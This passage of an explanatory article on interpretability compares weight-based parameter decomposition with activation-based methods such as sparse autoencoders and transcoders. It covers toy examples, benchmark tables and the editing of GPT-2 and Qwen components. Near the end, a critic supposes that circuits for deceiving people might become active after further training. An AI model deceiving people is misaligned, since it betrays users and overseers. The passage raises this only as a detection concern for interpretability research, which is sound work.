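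The slogan "parameters, not activations" combines three claims that people can accept separately. The first is that a network's mechanisms are parts of its weights. The second is that a decomposition should reproduce the weights and their effect on the output, rather than the activations. The third is that researchers should work out what the weights compute before they ask what the activations represent. The Anthropic researchers come close to accepting the first claim, but they reverse the order in the third by finding features first and then reading the weights between them.

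### The same weights can mean different things

A commenter on Apollo Research's post argued that no one can tell from the weights alone whether a network is safe. Someone could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is dangerous, because that depends on what A and B are.

The first neuron of the two-neuron network subtracts the second input from the first and returns zero if the result is negative. It measures an overdose if the inputs are a patient's dose and the highest safe dose, and the first team's lead if they are the goals scored by two football teams. The weights are the same in both cases, even though only the network that handles doses could hurt someone.

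The commenter is right, but activations have the same problem. An activation of 2 could mean two milligrams or two goals. To interpret it, people have to connect it to the inputs, which they can also do through the weights. A language model's inputs are tokens, which people can read, and one of its weight matrices converts each token into a vector. Dunefsky and colleagues used those vectors to find a latent for Polish surnames without running the model on any text. This is harder in later layers, where a mechanism's inputs are the results of many earlier ones, so researchers usually look at example texts instead. The argument therefore shows that researchers need data about the inputs, which is not quite the same as needing to decompose activations.

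The commenter also doubted that any study of a network's internals could reveal a concept the network lacks. For example, a dose checker that ignores the patient's age might look sensible inside, and someone would already have to know that age matters to notice the problem. This limits the study of parameters and the study of activations equally.

Lee Sharkey, who works on parameter decomposition at Goodfire, defends the opposite order, with computations first and representations second, in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. To see why, suppose a network's activations for pictures of cats fall into two groups, depending on how the cat is standing. If the rest of the network treats both groups alike, the network has only one concept, even though the activations look like two. Sharkey describes activations as "in some sense along for the ride",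 though he adds that they aren't quite that separable from the parameters.

These two arguments are about different questions. Example inputs show what causes an activation, while the later computation shows which differences between those inputs affect what the network does. Someone checking a network for safety needs to know both, and it isn't obvious that either has to be learned first.

### What parameter decomposition takes from activations

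Parameter decomposition itself uses activations at several stages. In the 2026 method, the transformer that predicts causal importance reads activations. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), who ran the method for *Weights Read and Write Features*, note that this transformer can also look ahead in the text. That seems sensible, since a subcomponent may matter at one word only because a later word attends to that word. But it means that the predicted importance can depend on information the language model didn't have when it processed the word.

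Researchers also use texts to label what each subcomponent does. Bushnaq and colleagues publish a browser that shows every subcomponent with example texts, highlighting the words where it is causally important and underlining those where it responds. Such labels can be useful. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a small hackathon study, fine-tunes the same 67-million-parameter model through chosen subcomponents. Performance improved as soon as the author switched to the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German.

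The choice of data can even affect what the components are. Suppose the two-neuron network only ever received two equal inputs, such as (2, 2). Its matrix W, with rows (1, −1) and (2, 1), would then always give zero for the first neuron and three times the shared input value for the second. A rank-one piece that reads the sum of the inputs and writes (0, 1.5) would reproduce this exactly, and so would one that reads only the first input and writes (0, 3).

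| Piece | What it adds on (2, 2) | What it adds on (3, 1) | Network's output on (3, 1) without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the total | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | 5 |
| Reads the first input | (0, 6) | (0, 9) | 4 |

The ablation test can't distinguish these pieces using the data, although removing them has different effects on an input like (3, 1). The test constrains the parts only in the directions that the data cover.

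Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, saw the same problem when they decomposed a 12-layer language model using only two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers normally complete with "np" and "pd". The subcomponents reproduced the model's predictions on both lines, but removing any of them badly disrupted the model's predictions on other text.

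Researchers also need data to work out how the components connect. As with transcoder latents, the directions that rank-one components read and write can't all be at right angles, so many components will appear connected even if the connection never matters. The Anthropic researchers therefore expect parameter decomposition to have similar interference. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, they had already seen many connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Weights alone don't show which features occur together in real text. Bushnaq and colleagues evidently accept this, because the arrows in their attribution graphs depend on activations and causal importances as well as weights.

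None of this refutes the claim that mechanisms are located in the weights. Researchers can use activations to find a piece of a weight matrix, then test it by removing it from the weights. The claim about fitting also holds in a weaker form. Training rewards subcomponents for adding up to the weights and preserving the output, and activations only help to predict which ones matter. The claim about order is harder to defend, since in practice researchers begin with the texts on which a subcomponent is active. What counts as a mechanism depends on the data as well as the weights, so the phrase "the network's mechanisms" is incomplete unless one specifies the inputs.

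### Tying weight components to activation features

Like a transcoder latent, a rank-one component reads one activation direction and writes another, so a list of such components is also a list of directions in activation space. Cao and colleagues use this similarity to combine the approaches. They approximate the output of a weight matrix W on an input x as

ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c,

where component c reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c, and g_c is a switch that is either 0 or 1. A transcoder has the same form if one ignores its constant offsets, sets v_c to the encoder direction and u_c to the decoder direction, and turns the switch on when v_c · x is positive. Cao and colleagues therefore count transcoders as a kind of parameter decomposition. This stretches the term, because a transcoder's pieces don't have to add up to any of the network's weights.

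In a transcoder, the encoder direction determines both whether a latent is active and how strongly. Cao and colleagues separate these two jobs in a method from September 2026 called Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition. An encoder turns the model's running vector r into a sparse list of latents, with about 32 active per token. A decoder rebuilds r from this list, as in a sparse autoencoder. Each latent also switches on one rank-one component, and together the active components have to reproduce the output of W. Apart from sparsity, training minimises

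‖Wx − ŷ‖² + λ‖r − r̂‖²,

where r̂ is the rebuilt running vector and λ sets how much the second term counts. A component is therefore always active together with a particular activation feature, which helps people interpret it.

Ideally, Cao and colleagues would find these pairs by intervention, removing each component to see which features change, or each feature to see which components change. With 36,864 components and as many features, they would have to test about 1.36 billion pairs at every training step. Sharing the latents avoids this testing. The method also compares ŷ with the output of the matrix itself, so the training signal doesn't pass through all the later layers. This reduces the compute needed for deep models, though training still took 2 billion tokens.

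They compared the methods on one weight matrix in each of three models. The scores below come from the odd-one-out test described earlier, in which guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-supported decomposition | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder treated as parameter decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| The 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
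| The same, ignoring importances of 0.1 or less | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

On GPT-2 small, the last two methods in the table differ only in how they count low importances. Ignoring the low importances gives a score equal to the transcoder's. This agrees with what Bushnaq and colleagues found in their own small model, but on the larger models their method did little better than guessing.

This is useful evidence from outside the group that developed parameter decomposition, but it comes from people with a competing method. They ran the older method on single matrices and used the same weighting of its losses for all three models, so better tuning might have improved its results. They also tried adjusting its sparsity automatically, which made little difference.

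Cao and colleagues also edited the models by deleting components from the weights. They chose target features from a separately trained sparse autoencoder, deleted the components with the largest estimated effect on those features, and measured how much of the resulting change fell on the targets. For single features in Qwen 3 8B, this share was 6.7 times as large as when they deleted random components, compared with 0.9 times for the older method. But even with the new method, only about 5% of the total change fell on the target feature. The transcoder version's share was almost as large, but it was only 2.5 times that of its own random baseline.

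The side effects may occur because the new method drops the conditions that the components add up to W and that the inactive ones are safe to ablate. An earlier example described a layer that copies a two-dimensional input, with one component for each of several directions. On the input (1, 0), the component for the 45° direction is switched off, so the decomposition treats it as irrelevant. But deleting it from the layer's weights changes the output from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and the ablation condition is meant to rule out such components.

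Cao and colleagues tested whether restoring the conditions would help. When they required the transcoder version's components to sum to W, its odd-one-out score on Qwen 3 8B fell from 0.60 to 0.36. Adding random ablation reduced it to 0.22. They still think the ablation condition is valuable, because it should let people edit components independently and prevent feature splitting, but they leave adapting it for future work.

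The drop in scores has at least two plausible explanations. The conditions may make training too difficult, at least in large models, or components may be easy to read because they are free to differ from the network's mechanisms. The odd-one-out test can't distinguish between these explanations, and Heap and colleagues' results on random networks are a reason not to trust readability alone. Apollo Research's worry about unused structure also applies, since the new method has to reproduce all of a matrix's output, even parts that later layers ignore.

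The method was more informative in a case study in which Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. In their test sentence, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model should predict "Mary" as the recipient. Earlier research had found attention heads that detect the repeated name and others that steer the model away from it. Cao and colleagues found components for these steps inside the heads and traced how one head's output feeds another. Deleting one query component and one key component largely removed the attention pattern that steers the model away from "John". But some components were too coarse, including one that responded to any word after a name when the task called for only the word after "John".

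These results support the claim about location, because researchers could trace and edit steps of a known computation in the weights. They count against the claim that a decomposition should avoid fitting activations, at least if the goal is to find parts of a large model that people can interpret. But a method that drops the ablation condition can't show whether those parts are the network's own mechanisms, so it usefully complements the older approach but doesn't refute it.

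### How far each approach has got

Activation-based methods have so far been applied to much larger models than parameter decomposition has. The table lists some of the largest models in published work on each approach.

| Approach | Model | How much of it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | GPT-4 | One layer |
| Attribution graphs from cross-layer transcoders | Claude 3.5 Haiku | All MLPs, one prompt at a time |
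| Circuits of neurons | Llama 3.1 8B | MLP neurons, for chosen tasks |
| Parameter decomposition with ablation | 67-million-parameter model | All 24 matrices in its layers |
| The same, for chosen data | 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting token embeddings | Mechanisms for two prompts |
| Activation-supported decomposition | GPT-2 small | All 72 matrices |
| Activation-supported decomposition | Qwen 3 8B | One matrix |

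Researchers have used the activation-based methods to trace how commercial models arrive at particular answers. Arora and colleagues repeated one of Anthropic's case studies on Llama 3.1 8B and got similar results using only neurons, without having to train transcoders. Researchers have mostly used parameter decomposition to explain or edit narrow behaviours in small models, such as completing emoticons.

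Parameter decomposition is also the newer approach, so its more limited reach is weak evidence about where mechanisms are. That limit matters more to someone who needs to examine a large model today, because they will probably have to start from activations. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote when announcing the 2026 method that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Vigouroux and Sharkey sound more cautious, describing a full decomposition of a large model as costly and risky because it would require several orders of magnitude more scale, without a known right answer to guide the work.

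Their alternative, published in July 2026, decomposes only the mechanisms that a model uses on chosen inputs. Training alternates between this target data and ordinary text. Each weight matrix gets a small set of rank-one subcomponents and a catch-all component for everything else. On the target data, an adversary can remove any amount of the catch-all, so the subcomponents must be sufficient without it. On ordinary text, the catch-all stays fully on.

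The importance penalty applies to the subcomponents on both kinds of text, but not to the catch-all. Anything the model needs only for ordinary text therefore moves into the catch-all, and the subcomponents interfere as little as possible with other inputs. This fixes the problem with decomposing two lines of Python alone, where nothing constrained how the subcomponents behaved on other inputs.

Vigouroux and Sharkey first tested the method on toy models, and then on the 67-million-parameter model with the two lines of Python as the target. Next, they decomposed the same model using code in CSS, a language for styling web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents instead of 9,972. On CSS, a model made only from these subcomponents behaved fairly similarly to the original, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. The divergence was at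 least 2 on every other language tested, and on English text the reduced model often just predicted "the".

In the 12-layer model, the method found 248 subcomponents for the two lines of Python. Vigouroux and Sharkey could remove the model's knowledge of either abbreviation with almost no effect on other text. They then swapped the directions that two pairs of subcomponents write, scaling them to match. The edited models completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while most other predictions hardly changed.

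The swap is good evidence that these subcomponents capture how the model stores the two associations, because training never rewarded the subcomponents for being swappable. The developers ran the test themselves, but they report trying only these two pairs, so they didn't pick the best of many attempts. Memorised abbreviations are an easy case, though, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect broader knowledge to be harder to edit. They also warn that the method may miss a mechanism if another can do the same job. The subcomponents describe only how the model handles the target data, so they may not match those from a full decomposition.

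A method for chosen data also requires someone to choose the data. This is easy for CSS, but harder for a behaviour that researchers don't yet know about.

One critic of the 2026 method raised another concern about larger models: parameter decomposition looks for parts that matter on few tokens, but the most important circuits may be active almost all the time. Circuits for deceiving people, for instance, might rarely be active on a model's original training data but become much more active after further training. The developers replied that their method can find parts that are always active, such as the pair of subcomponents that attends to the previous token. They conceded that it would have difficulty separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

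Weight decomposition can struggle to separate circuits that the model needs on almost every token. Suppose a weight matrix contains two rank-one circuits, and the model needs each on 60% of tokens, independently of the other. If the decomposition separates them, an average of 1.2 components are important per token. If it splits the matrix into two pieces that each mix both circuits, both pieces are important whenever the model needs either circuit, which is on 84% of tokens, so the average is 1.68. Training therefore clearly favours the correct split. But if the model needs each circuit on 99% of tokens, the averages are 1.98 and 1.9998, and training barely favours the correct split. Sparse autoencoders also depend on sparsity, so starting from activations wouldn't necessarily make such circuits easier to separate.
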